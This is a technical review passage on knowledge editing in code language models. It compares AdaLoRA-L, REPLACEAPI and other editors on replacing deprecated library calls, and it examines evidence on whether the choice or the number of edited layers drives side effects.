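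The main score is the percentage of completed lines that contain the expected function. A stricter score requires the whole line to match, including the arguments. Lin and colleagues ran every method five times and reported the median.

An unedited model should score 100 on specificity, because the test compares it with itself. The actual scores were 99.3 for Qwen2.5-Coder, 99.5 for CodeGemma and 86.4 for DeepSeek-Coder. Lin and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to outputs varying between runs, even when the model always picks its most likely token. DeepSeek-Coder's gap is surprisingly large for that explanation. Whatever the cause, an edited DeepSeek-Coder should be compared with 86.4, not 100.

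### Ten editors on the same task

Lin and colleagues first compared ten existing editors. Besides ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, LoRA and AdaLoRA, they tested PMET, which also locates and rewrites feed-forward weights, and FT-L, which fine-tunes the feed-forward part of a single layer and limits how much its weights can change. They also tested GRACE and a variant, A-GRACE, which adds a trained encoder to help it recognize rewordings. The tenth editor, MALMEN, trains a second network to predict the weight changes.

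The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder. The first three columns show how often the completion contained the new function. The last column compares the edited model's completions of unrelated code with the unedited model's, using BLEU, which measures overlap in short runs of tokens.

| Editor | Effectiveness | Generalization | Portability | Similarity on unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
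| None | 2.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 97.6 |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 47.9 |
| A-GRACE | 98.0 | 70.3 | 19.5 | 92.7 |
| GRACE | 97.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 97.5 |
| FT-L | 58.4 | 48.8 | 16.2 | 95.0 |
| MALMEN | 53.8 | 48.6 | 42.9 | 57.9 |
| LoRA | 24.0 | 17.4 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 7.1 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 82.6 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 89.1 |
| PMET | 5.9 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 94.4 |
| ROME | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 40.9 |

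AdaLoRA was clearly the best at getting the new function into the model's answers. On DeepSeek-Coder, it scored 98.3 on effectiveness, against 71.6 for the next best editor, and 93.9 against 52.4 on generalization. Its lead was smaller on portability, at 58.0 against 40.8. But it also did a lot of damage. After the edits, Qwen2.5-Coder still called the same function as before on only 49.2% of unrelated prompts, CodeGemma on 51.2% and DeepSeek-Coder on 55.0%.

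GRACE's edits hardly apply to anything except the original prompt, which makes its near-perfect score on unrelated code less impressive. An editor that did nothing would also keep every unrelated answer, so specificity is informative only alongside the other three scores.

The methods that locate and rewrite feed-forward weights barely worked, and ROME even made Qwen2.5-Coder slightly less likely to give the new function. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the methods being designed for facts with a subject, a relation and an object, whereas a function call in the middle of a program has no obvious subject. This is plausible, but the choice of layers may also have been unsuitable. The layers came from earlier benchmarks (layer 5 for ROME and layers 4 to 8 for the others), and Lin and colleagues did not run causal tracing on the three code models to check them.

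Plain LoRA's poor result probably has a different cause, unstable training. LoRA trained the same attention matrices as AdaLoRA, with the same rank of 8, 30 passes and learning rate of 0.005. Lin and colleagues attribute its result to the equal rank in every matrix, which might make an edit less precise but would hardly leave a model unable to write code. On the prompts used to train LoRA, the similarity between Qwen2.5-Coder's completion and the correct line fell from 40.4 before editing to 9.7 after, and no whole line was correct. When training makes a model worse on its own training examples, it has usually become unstable. The learning rate of 0.005 is five times the one Pletenev and colleagues used for their rank-1 adapters, and they saw considerable damage even at that lower rate.

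If the learning rate was too high for LoRA, it may also have been too high for AdaLoRA, which did not fail outright but changed about half of the unrelated answers. That would make AdaLoRA an unusually easy baseline to improve on.

### What AdaLoRA-L changes

Lin and colleagues think AdaLoRA harms unrelated answers because it edits every layer, including the shared ones. Their alternative, AdaLoRA-L, uses the mean squared gradients to distinguish shared layers from target-specific ones, then freezes the shared layers and trains only target-specific ones. It freezes eight layers and trains eight in both the 36-layer Qwen2.5-Coder and the 24-layer DeepSeek-Coder, and it freezes four and trains four in the 18-layer CodeGemma.

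AdaLoRA-L leaves many more layers unchanged than it classifies as shared. When it edits Qwen2.5-Coder, it changes eight layers and freezes 28, but only eight of the frozen layers are shared, meaning they scored high for everything.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeGemma | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity, unedited | 99.3 | 99.5 | 86.4 |
| Specificity, AdaLoRA | 49.2 | 51.2 | 55.0 |
| Specificity, AdaLoRA-L | 88.1 | 85.8 | 80.0 |
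| Portability, AdaLoRA | 71.4 | 74.2 | 58.0 |
| Portability, AdaLoRA-L | 74.3 | 84.3 | 75.3 |
| HumanEval, unedited | 46.9 | 31.1 | 29.9 |
| HumanEval, AdaLoRA | 36.6 | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| HumanEval, AdaLoRA-L | 46.3 | 31.7 | 29.3 |

AdaLoRA-L recovered 78% of the specificity that AdaLoRA had lost on Qwen2.5-Coder, 72% on CodeGemma and 80% on DeepSeek-Coder. Effectiveness also rose slightly on all three models, reaching 99.2 on CodeGemma and 98.4 on DeepSeek-Coder. Generalization improved on two models and fell from 93.9 to 93.0 on DeepSeek-Coder. The gains in specificity and portability were statistically significant, and specificity also improved in versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

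HumanEval has 164 short programming problems, and the score is the percentage that the model solves on its first try. After editing with AdaLoRA, Qwen2.5-Coder solved about 17 fewer problems. With AdaLoRA-L, each model's score changed by about one problem, which could easily be noise. Even so, Qwen2.5-Coder called a different function than before the edit on roughly one in nine of the similar prompts.

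The remaining damage varied by library. PyTorch edits had a specificity of 68.2 on DeepSeek-Coder and 75.3 on CodeGemma, compared with 91.3 and 88.6 for TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. Lin and colleagues see no consistent pattern across libraries. PyTorch's scores may be lower because several of its replacement calls begin with the same words, as torch.linalg.svd() and torch.linalg.norm() do. An edit that makes "torch.linalg" more likely for one function might also make it more likely where the model used to call a different PyTorch function.

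AdaLoRA-L was faster than AdaLoRA, averaging 3.8 seconds per edit against 5.1, because it trains fewer weights. ROME took 8.8 seconds and PMET 31.8. Most of the methods needed about 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a high-end consumer card is enough.

### Correcting the name after the model has written it

A much simpler way to deal with a deprecated function is to let the model write it and then replace it. Wang and colleagues proposed this method, called REPLACEAPI. A program checks each completion against the list of deprecated functions. If it finds one, it deletes that function and everything after it, inserts the replacement, and has the model continue from there. The model's weights never change. In their own tests, this fixed more than 85% of the deprecated calls in every open model they tried.

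Lin and colleagues compared REPLACEAPI with AdaLoRA-L on EDAPIBench.

| | CodeGemma, AdaLoRA-L | CodeGemma, REPLACEAPI | DeepSeek-Coder, AdaLoRA-L | DeepSeek-Coder, REPLACEAPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, function | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 98.0 |
| Effectiveness, whole line | 91.9 | 21.7 | 89.7 | 13.3 |
| Generalization, function | 81.8 | 66.2 | 93.0 | 78.8 |
| Generalization, whole line | 41.5 | 12.0 | 55.6 | 9.0 |
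| Portability, function | 84.3 | 96.6 | 75.3 | 97.6 |
| Portability, whole line | 17.1 | 22.7 | 10.3 | 14.2 |
| Specificity, function | 85.8 | 98.0 | 80.0 | 86.3 |

REPLACEAPI scores below 100 on effectiveness because the model sometimes extends the name it has just received, for example turning torch.linalg.eig into torch.linalg.eigvalsh. It scores lower on generalization because the model no longer produces the deprecated function for some of the rewritten prompts, leaving nothing to replace.

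The evidence that editing teaches a model how to use the new function, beyond its name, is weak. Lin and colleagues argue that AdaLoRA-L is better at producing calls with the right arguments because it updates the model's knowledge of the function instead of just swapping the name. The whole-line scores for effectiveness seem to support this, but they come from the prompts used for the edit, where the model has presumably trained on the line it must produce. Portability is the fairer test because the code is new to the edited model. On that test, REPLACEAPI produced more correct whole lines on both models, although the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder.

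The speed advantage of editing also depends on how often the model makes the mistake. On EDAPIBench, REPLACEAPI took 3.31, 1.83 and 1.87 seconds per prompt on the three models, about twice as long as the edited models, because it usually had to generate the line twice. Almost all of the benchmark's prompts trigger the mistake, but in the pool of code they were drawn from, the filter found a consistent mistake in only about 2% of cases or fewer. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, report deprecated functions in 4.9% to 10.8% of completions when the surrounding code was up to date, and in 22.7% to 63.0% on a set made up mostly of older code. REPLACEAPI would therefore rarely need the second generation in a modern codebase, though it might need it constantly in an old one.

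REPLACEAPI has another drawback, which does not depend on frequency. It can check a completion only after the model has finished it, so an editor can't show the text as the model generates it. Lin and colleagues recommend REPLACEAPI for closed models, whose weights users can't change, and for cases where only the function's name matters. They prefer AdaLoRA-L for open models in interactive tools, and for functions whose arguments or behaviour have changed.

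A third option is to put the library's documentation in the prompt. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) reports a 60% improvement in how often models used the replacement for a deprecated function with the documentation, the largest gain for any type of change it tested. This also leaves the weights unchanged, but someone has to find the right page and the model has to process it every time.

### Which layers, or how many

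Lin and colleagues ran two more experiments that help separate the effect of which layers an edit changes from the effect of how many it changes.

In one test, the researchers kept the number of edited layers the same (eight, or four for CodeGemma) and varied the number of frozen shared layers from zero to twelve. Freezing more of them raised specificity and lowered portability, while effectiveness and generalization hardly changed. This is the study's best evidence that it matters which layers are edited, because the number of edited layers stayed the same.

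In the other, they kept the frozen layers fixed and varied the number of edited layers from one to ten. Editing more layers lowered specificity. It improved the other three scores up to about eight layers for Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder and four for CodeGemma, where the gains were smaller. The number of edited layers therefore also matters, and the main comparison between AdaLoRA and AdaLoRA-L changes both factors at once.

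Lin and colleagues argue that shared layers hold general knowledge and that editing them damages it, so freezing them improves specificity. They add that freezing reduces portability because unfamiliar code takes more general knowledge to process. This second argument doesn't follow, because a frozen layer still runs and the model can still use the knowledge in it. If anything, leaving that knowledge intact should help the model with unfamiliar code.

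Freezing the shared layers may weaken the edit, which would explain the results at least as well as the idea that those layers hold general knowledge. When no layers are frozen, the edit presumably goes to the layers with the highest scores, including the shared ones. Freezing the shared layers moves the edit to layers where the same change in the weights has less effect on the new answer. If training used the Adam optimizer, as LoRA training usually does, the weights wouldn't move further to compensate, so the edit would get weaker. A weaker edit might still be enough for the one prompt it trained on, but it would carry over less to new code and disturb unrelated code less, as Lin and colleagues observed.

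The portability results also suggest that the strength of the edit matters. AdaLoRA edits every layer and freezes none, yet its portability is lower than AdaLoRA-L's on all three models, by 17 points on DeepSeek-Coder. If editing more layers and freezing fewer both improve portability, the trend must reverse somewhere between ten layers and the full model. A likely reason is that AdaLoRA's edits are so strong that they interfere with the model's ability to process new code, including code that calls for the edited function. The drop in HumanEval scores is consistent with this explanation.

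### How specific are the specific layers?

Different functions must share many of their "target-specific" layers. EDAPIBench covers 75 target functions for Qwen2.5-Coder, and AdaLoRA-L chooses eight layers for each from the 28 that aren't frozen. That makes 600 choices, so the average unfrozen layer is chosen for about 21 functions. For DeepSeek-Coder, AdaLoRA-L chooses eight of 16 unfrozen layers each time, so the average unfrozen layer is chosen for half of the functions.

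The selection could still be useful. If a layer mattered for 21 functions and not for the other 54, it would make sense to edit it only for those 21. But this is a matter of degree and quite different from finding where the model stores one function.

It also means that corrections would accumulate in the same layers. If a developer applied all 75 corrections to one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder, the average unfrozen layer would receive about 21 edits. The frozen layers would not change, but low-rank edits made one after another can do much more damage than single ones. The specificity scores for AdaLoRA-L don't show how well the method would work under such repeated editing.

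### The missing comparison with random layers

The obvious control is to edit eight layers picked at random from those that aren't frozen. Lin and colleagues don't report this test, though some other studies of layer selection have included random layers. If random layers did as well, the scores for individual functions would add nothing, and the benefit would come from editing fewer layers and avoiding the most sensitive ones. Clearly worse results from random layers would be good evidence for choosing layers separately for each target.

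DeepSeek-Coder would be a poor model for this test. With 16 unfrozen layers, a random set of eight would share four layers with the chosen set on average, which would make any difference between the two sets harder to detect. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the average overlap would be only 2.3 layers.

A second useful control would be to tune AdaLoRA itself. Lin and colleagues chose how many layers to freeze and edit in AdaLoRA-L after comparing different numbers on the benchmark, while the existing editors used settings from earlier benchmarks. This favors AdaLoRA-L, since nobody looked for a learning rate or training length at which AdaLoRA would have preserved more unrelated answers. AdaLoRA-L also appears to have used AdaLoRA's learning rate on fewer layers, which made its edit gentler. Training all the layers more gently might close much of the gap.

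FT-L shows that a small edit can preserve specificity without scoring layers. It changes one feed-forward part and uses a learning rate a tenth of AdaLoRA's. Its specificity was higher than AdaLoRA-L's on all three models. On DeepSeek-Coder, the similarity score on unrelated code was 85.5 for FT-L and 79.5 for AdaLoRA-L, against 85.8 for the unedited model. But FT-L was much less effective, at 57.2 against 98.4, and its portability was 40.8 against 75.3. So AdaLoRA-L offers a better compromise for someone who needs the correction to work, despite its lower specificity.

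The compromise isn't always so bad for FT-L. On StarCoder2, a fourth model Lin and colleagues report on, FT-L scored 80.8 on effectiveness and 55.0 on portability, compared with 83.4 and 64.2 for AdaLoRA. Its similarity score on unrelated code was 89.0, while AdaLoRA's was 71.1. FT-L changed only a single layer, which nobody had selected for the target, yet it came fairly close to AdaLoRA's edit of the whole model and did much less damage to unrelated code.

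### What the benchmark counts as right

EDAPIBench has one expected function for each place. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with the original study, argues that this is too restrictive. In its example, a program must check whether an object is close enough to its goal. Of five completions by the same model, one used the deprecated torch.norm and one used its replacement, torch.linalg.norm. The other three used functions such as torch.abs and torch.isclose, which define closeness differently but are also plausible. Training the model toward torch.linalg.norm does nothing to preserve these alternatives.

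EDAPIBench's filter only partly avoids this problem. It keeps prompts where the model suggested the deprecated function in all three attempts, but the model always chose the most likely token, so the attempts were bound to be nearly the same. The filter shows the model's first choice but little about what else it might have written. When Liu and colleagues sampled five varied completions and kept prompts where at least one used the deprecated function, they got 6,055 prompts for Qwen2.5-Coder, more than four times as many.

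The same objection applies to specificity. If an edit makes the model call a different function that works just as well, EDAPIBench counts it as damage. The specificity scores of 49.2 for AdaLoRA and 88.1 for AdaLoRA-L are therefore probably somewhat too low, but AdaLoRA-L should still do better.

Liu and colleagues prefer to train the model away from the deprecated function without specifying a replacement. Of the eight methods they compared, the best overall also trained on completions that the model should keep. All eight used LoRA in every layer, so Liu and colleagues too relied on the training objective, not the choice of layers, to limit side effects. They did not include AdaLoRA-L in the comparison. Tran and colleagues found a drawback to discouraging the old function. On StarCoder2, one such method cut deprecated calls from 57.4% to 11.7%, but completions that used neither the old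 function nor its replacement rose from 35.4% to 69.7%. Some of these may be good alternatives, but others are surely mistakes.

Tran and colleagues also object that Lin and colleagues' approach is local and may not carry over to code the model hasn't seen. The portability scores partly address this objection. After a single edit, AdaLoRA-L gave the new function in 74% to 84% of cases where the surrounding code was entirely different. This is good for training on one example, but roughly one case in five remains uncorrected.

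### From one line of code to other kinds of edit

All of these scores depend on a single completed line. Lin and colleagues explain that testing longer code would require separate test cases for more than 3,000 prompts, many of which don't contain enough context to determine what the program should do next. But a line can contain the right function and still not run. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, models that had the documentation for a modified function followed the change 87% of the time, but only 58% of their programs ran. Those changes were to a function's arguments or usage, which are harder than a change of name, but Lin and colleagues recommend editing for these same cases.

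Chhetri, Siddique and Farooq (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, ask whether edits lead to genuine adaptation or only superficial fixes. They tested five of the same ten editors on 797 programming tasks with invented changes, such as replacing math.sqrt() with math.square_root(), which doesn't exist. Lin and colleagues criticize these changes as unrealistic, but inventing a function has the advantage that the model can't have learned it beforehand.

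In EDAPIBench, the model has usually been trained on both the deprecated function and its replacement. Every function in the benchmark was deprecated before the training data for Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeGemma ended, so that data probably included the replacements. An edit then mostly has to make the replacement more likely than the deprecated function, which may take a much smaller change than teaching the model something new. Six of DeepSeek-Coder's functions, with 38 edits between them, were deprecated after its training data ended, which allows a limited check. Effectiveness, generalization and specificity were about the same for these as for the rest, and portability was slightly lower. Liu and colleagues, however, found functions deprecated after the cutoff considerably harder to remove. Thirty-eight edits are too few for a firm conclusion, and even these functions may have had replacements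 that existed before the old ones were deprecated.

For factual edits, such as a new chief scientist at a company, the right answer may not appear in the training data. It's also unclear whether the same layers would count as shared if the targets were facts about people and places instead of calls to Python libraries. The results for AdaLoRA-L are therefore much better evidence about correcting code in small models than about editing knowledge in general.

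## Whether it matters which layers are edited, or only how many

AdaLoRA-L has better specificity than AdaLoRA, which could be because it edits well-chosen layers or just because it edits fewer layers. A good importance score is worth computing if the choice of layers matters. If only the number matters, one could instead pick layers at random or make smaller changes to every layer.

To separate the effect of which layers are edited from the effect of how many, experiments have to vary the layers while keeping their number fixed. Several groups have run such experiments, but none combined single-fact LoRA edits, randomly chosen layers and a thorough test of specificity.

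### Early, middle and late layers

In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained LoRA adapters on eight early, eight middle, eight late, or all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with rank 8 in each trained layer. They taught the model 25 invented facts, such as that the capital of Norvessa is Lumo, using eight training examples per fact, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

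Some test questions asked for the fact directly or in a paraphrase. Others asked about it in a less familiar way, such as "Which city is Norvessa governed from?" A third set had similar-looking questions with a different answer, such as "Is Norvessa's capital Merin?", where the model should say no. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Layers trained | Direct questions | Less familiar questions | Look-alikes |
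|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 89.6 | 82.0 | 33.3 |
| Early 8 | 32.4 | 20.4 | 37.6 |
| Middle 8 | 38.0 | 35.3 | 46.9 |
| Late 8 | 52.1 | 63.1 | 57.1 |

Training only the late layers gave a look-alike score 23.8 points higher than training all 32 layers, but the model learned the facts much less well. The gap could therefore come from weaker learning, because a model that has learned less has less to misapply. Before any training, Llama scored 99.3% on the look-alikes, largely because it had no new answer to overuse.

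The three groups of eight make a better comparison, since they have the same number of layers and the same rank. The late layers had the best look-alike score of the three, 19.6 points ahead of the early layers. They should have had the worst if the score depended only on how little the model had learned. Three seeds leave a lot of uncertainty (the 95% interval runs from 3.3 to 30.7 points), but the direction of the difference is hard to explain unless it matters which layers are edited.

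The calibration runs, in which Ramnauth and Scassellati varied the number of training examples, support the same conclusion. Training all 32 layers on four examples per fact instead of eight gave a score of 58.4% on direct questions, fairly close to the late layers' 52.1%, but the look-alike score was 30.7%, against 57.1% for the late layers. Weaker learning alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the late layers' advantage, though this is an inference from what appears to be a single run, and having fewer examples may itself make a model worse at judging when a fact applies.

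A bigger worry is that if most of the questions in the look-alike test resemble the one about Merin, a model that always said no would get them right. Ramnauth and Scassellati checked for this kind of default in three of their other tasks but report no such check for facts. In one of those three tasks, on following procedures, the late-layer adapters wrongly gave the default answer to 8.3% of ordinary questions, while the all-layer adapters never did.

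The look-alikes also concern the edited subjects, so they can't show whether the model still answers unrelated questions correctly, such as what the capital of France is. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not test unrelated benchmarks, but they say future work that does would clarify whether localized training reduces collateral change or merely redistributes it.

### Parameters, tasks and models

An adapter on all 32 layers has four times as many trainable parameters as one on eight layers at the same rank. To see whether this explained the differences, Ramnauth and Scassellati ran two more comparisons with roughly equal parameter counts. In one they raised the rank of the eight-layer adapters to 32, and in the other they cut the rank of the all-layer adapter to 2.

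| Adapter | Direct questions | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, rank 8 | 88.3 | 33.1 |
| Late layers, rank 32 | 50.1 | 56.0 |
| All layers, rank 2 | 87.2 | 40.9 |
| Late layers, rank 8 | 50.9 | 57.3 |

The number of parameters evidently made little difference. Quadrupling the rank did not make the late layers learn more facts, and the all-layer adapter learned nearly as many with a quarter of its parameters. The all-layer adapter's look-alike score may have improved a little at rank 2, but the three runs varied too much to be sure.

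Edits with the same number of parameters can still differ in strength. An adapter on 32 layers makes 32 changes, and the rank doesn't limit the size of any of them. Neither control matched the size of the change in the model's outputs, so a smaller overall change could explain the gap between editing eight layers and editing all of them.

In the other tasks, training fewer layers did not consistently mean fewer side effects. When the task was to learn an invented word, such as "daxel" for bird, training the eight late layers gave a look-alike score of 33.7, slightly below the 39.7 for all 32. When the task was to learn a rule, such as asking for a recipient if a request to write an email doesn't name one, the all-layer adapter was the best at not applying the rule where it didn't belong. It scored 89.6, compared with 85.8 for the middle layers and 64.2 for the late ones.

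Some of these figures are unstable. For invented words, editing the eight early layers gave a look-alike score of 68.0 in the main experiment and 46.4 in the control runs, although the rank and number of layers were the same. The late-layer result for facts was much more stable, at 57.1 and 57.3.

Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the experiments on Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. For facts, they chose to replicate the comparison between late and early layers on the less familiar questions. Editing late layers worked better in all five models, by margins from 7.8 points on Gemma to 63.3 on OLMo. This supports the claim that the location of an edit affects how well a model can use a new fact. The comparison doesn't test whether a model misapplies the fact less when only late layers are edited than when all layers are, which was the result most relevant to confining an edit.

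The replication included one direct test of side effects with the number of layers fixed. In all five models, training the middle layers was better than training the late layers at keeping a learned rule from spreading, by 10.0 to 25.1 points. This is the study's most robust evidence that location matters for side effects, although it comes from rules rather than facts. The best location also depended heavily on the model. Differences between models accounted for 34.2% of the variation in the results, and differences between tasks for 25.0%.

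### One layer chosen by gradients or at random

Editing methods in the ROME family usually change a single layer, so the number of layers doesn't vary. Datta and colleagues tested their gradient score with R-ROME, a version of ROME that fixes a problem with repeated edits. For each of three models, they compared the result of editing the layer that the score selected with the average result of editing each of three randomly chosen layers. These are the results on zsRE, in percent.

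| Model | Layer | Effectiveness | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Random | 85.4 | 59.2 | 97.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | Gradient-chosen | 98.5 | 81.5 | 95.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Random | 95.8 | 81.2 | 98.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Gradient-chosen | 96.3 | 89.9 | 99.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | Random | 82.0 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | Gradient-chosen | 95.4 | 88.0 | 77.4 |

The score clearly helps to find a layer where the edit works, but not one where it disturbs fewer unrelated answers. Random layers kept more unrelated answers on two of the three models, and on the third the difference was less than half a point. Some of the random layers' specificity probably comes from failed edits, since an edit too weak to install the new answer may also be too weak to disturb others. zsRE also draws its test facts at random, so it misses most of the damage to facts closely related to the edited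 one.

The choice of layer can still matter. Datta and colleagues also tested SaLEM, an older method that selects layers by their gradients. On GPT-2 XL and the same dataset, R-ROME edits to the layers that SaLEM chose had an effectiveness of 69.1% and a specificity of only 64.1%. Like the other edits, these changed one layer each, and they worked less often, so neither the number of layers nor a higher success rate can explain the extra damage. Most layers are probably about equally safe on this test, while a few are very bad. Three random draws per model are too few to confirm that, but if it is true, the main benefit of choosing carefully is to avoid the bad layers.

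AdaLoRA-L is also based on the assumption that different targets need different layers. Datta and colleagues tested a version of this idea by editing every layer in turn for every fact. They compared the best layer for each edit, picked with hindsight, with the single layer that did best on average, which they call a golden layer. On zsRE, picking the best layer for each edit raised the effectiveness of R-ROME from 99.9% to 100% on GPT-2 XL and from 96.7% to 96.9% on LLaMA2-7B. The largest reported gap was on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, where Gemma3-12B went from 85.4% to 93.0%.

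These gaps are upper limits on the gain from using a score to choose a layer for each edit, because the hindsight figure always takes the best of dozens of attempts. For ordinary short facts, there is almost nothing left to gain in effectiveness. The comparison doesn't cover specificity, so choosing layers for each target might still reduce side effects, but showing that would require separate evidence.

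A golden layer found on a tenth of a dataset usually worked well on the rest, and often on other datasets too, but it did not carry over between models. This agrees with Ramnauth and Scassellati's finding that the model mattered more than the task.

### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

According to Datta and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing scores often correlated poorly with editing success across several versions of the editing problem. Causal tracing restores clean activations to find where a fact passes through the model, so its scores should identify the best layer to edit if an edit has to change a fact where the model stores it. Follow-up work by Hase on more models found that knowing which layer was edited predicted success better than the tracing score did.

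Tracing can still be right about where a fact passes through, because the layer that supplies a model's current answer may not be the easiest place to change it. Suppose an early layer supplies "Paris" as the location of the Louvre. An edit to a later layer that played no part in that answer can leave the early layer's contribution alone and add a stronger one for "Rome", so the model answers "Rome".

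The main defence of tracing is that it still beats chance. Datta and colleagues found that layers chosen by tracing did better than random ones, but not as well as layers chosen by their own gradient score. The gradient score's advantage over tracing was often small. Across three editors on GPT-2 XL, it averaged 1.94% on a score that combines all the criteria. On Gemma3-12B it was larger, with effectiveness on WikiBio up to 19.2% higher.

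Both sides could be right, because tracing might find a reasonable region of a model on average without identifying which layer suits a particular fact. This is an inference, but it would explain why tracing scores correlate poorly with editing success yet lead to better layers than random selection.

This dispute is not mainly about side effects. With R-ROME on GPT-2 XL, the layers chosen by tracing had slightly higher specificity than those chosen by gradients, at 96.1% against 95.4% on zsRE and 56.9% against 55.9% on WikiBio. So a method that is better at finding layers where edits succeed may be no better, or slightly worse, at finding layers where they do little harm. Datta and colleagues also cite work in which tracing scores did not predict how much an edit would distort the model's representations.

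### A search of 160 locations

Yang and colleagues, who also compared depth-first and breadth-first training, ran the widest search for good places to edit. They tried five targets in each of LLaMA-3-8B's 32 layers, or 160 locations in total: the whole layer, its attention part, its feed-forward part, and two of the feed-forward matrices separately. These matrices were the up-projection, which expands the representation, and the down-projection, which returns it to its normal size. They trained the weights at each location directly, without LoRA, on 1,000 zsRE edits, and did the same for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

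Almost all of the edits succeeded at almost every location, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact was stored. Success on reworded prompts varied much more. It peaked in the early layers (roughly 3 to 8), fell in the middle, rose to a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25 and then fell again. General ability, measured on mathematics, translation and MMLU, also held up best when early or later layers were edited, but editing later layers preserved it better.

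| Model | Location that Yang and colleagues selected |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Down-projection, layer 22 |
| Mistral-7B | Whole of layer 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Down-projection, layer 6 |

These choices put general ability ahead of generalization because paraphrases in the training data can improve generalization. The down-projection in a later layer was a good choice for all three models, even where it wasn't the best. Someone who cared most about generalization to rewordings would have picked earlier layers.

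The search also shows that the amount of change matters. Within a layer, training the whole feed-forward part gave better results on rewordings than training one of its matrices, but general ability was lower and less stable. The feed-forward part has three matrices of equal size, so training all of it changes three times as many weights. Yang and colleagues also tried training several layers and the full model, but dropped both options because of poor results and damage to general ability. They don't give figures in their account of the search. They also don't mention adjusting the learning rate for each location, so some of the damage from larger updates could come from a learning rate that was too high for them.

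How much the exact choice of layer matters varied between larger versions of Qwen2.5. Yang and colleagues edited the down-projection either in layer 6, as in the small model, or at the same relative depth as in that model. In the 72-billion-parameter version, which has 80 layers, the same relative depth meant layer 19, and the general ability score was almost the same for layer 6 (63.6) and layer 19 (63.9). The choice mattered more in the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 63.7 before editing, 60.3 after editing layer 6, and 64.7 after editing at the same relative depth.

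All of this concerns general ability after 1,000 edits, so it leaves open how many neighbouring facts the edits spoiled at each location.

### One layer against all of them

Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, varied the number of layers instead. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with passages of free text, which contain much more information than a single subject and object. They used AdaLoRA to train either one middle layer or all layers, and in each case varied which attention matrices they trained.

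Their scores measure how similar two texts are in meaning. The score for paraphrased questions compares the edited model's reply with the new text. The specificity score compares the edited model's replies on unrelated matters with the unedited model's, so identical replies would score 100.

| Matrices trained | Layers | Original question | Paraphrased question | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
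| None (unedited) | – | 64.0 | 40.2 | 100 |
| Query | One | 68.6 | 42.3 | 96.7 |
| Query | All | 100 | 53.0 | 84.5 |
| Query and value | One | 74.2 | 44.5 | 90.5 |
| Query and value | All | 100 | 80.4 | 78.4 |
| All four | One | 99.8 | 51.2 | 87.6 |
| All four | All | 100 | 82.6 | 77.2 |

Restricting the edit to one layer raised specificity by about 10 to 12 points and lowered the score on paraphrased questions every time. With all four matrices edited, the one-layer model reproduced the new text almost perfectly when asked the original question. On paraphrased questions, however, its answers were only 11 points closer to the new text than the unedited model's, compared with 42 points for the all-layer edit.

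The most useful comparison is between two edits that changed different numbers of layers but had similar results. Training only the query matrix in all layers scored 53.0 on paraphrased questions and 84.5 on specificity, while training all four matrices in one layer scored 51.2 and 87.6. The two edits generalized about equally well and did about equal damage. The one-layer edit was perhaps slightly better, and it led by five points on a measure of specificity based on shared words. Most of the apparent benefit of editing one layer therefore seems to come from making a weaker edit. This is an inference from two rows of a table, and Xiong and colleagues did not try to match the edits in strength.

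Training the original weights directly produced a far greater difference between one layer and all layers. With the down-projection, specificity was 80.4 for one layer and 3.7 for all of them. But the all-layer model scored only 18.4 on the question used for the edit, far below the unedited model's 64.0. The likely cause is unstable training, as with plain LoRA's failure on function calls, so this is better evidence that the learning rate was too high than that editing many layers does harm. One row of these results also looks wrong. Specificity is listed as 78.0 for training the query, value and down-projection matrices together in all layers, although training only the query and value matrices, or only the down-projection, had ruined the model.

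The damage mostly did not show up on general benchmarks. Editing all four matrices in all layers with AdaLoRA lowered specificity by 22.8 points but lowered accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions by only about one point. Layers that looked equally good in Yang and colleagues' search could therefore differ considerably in specificity.

### Whether training other layers harms an edit

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested whether edits survive later training when the edited layers are frozen, meaning their weights stay the same, and only the other layers are trained. They inserted CounterFact edits into Llama2-7B with AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned the model on common-sense questions with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. They expected that training only the non-edited layers would preserve the edits.

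They report that training only the non-edited layers erased more edits than training every layer, and that training only the edited layers erased the most. However, this order depends on what looks like a copying error. For Llama2 after all-layer training, their table gives success rates of 98.00% for 100 edits and 90.55% for 1,000, which are exactly the paper's figures for GPT-2 XL. Elsewhere, the paper gives 61.00% and 56.90% for Llama2 under the same conditions. With those figures substituted, the results are as follows:

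| Llama2-7B | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| After training all layers | 61.0% | 56.9% |
| After training only the edited layers | 66.0% | 57.8% |
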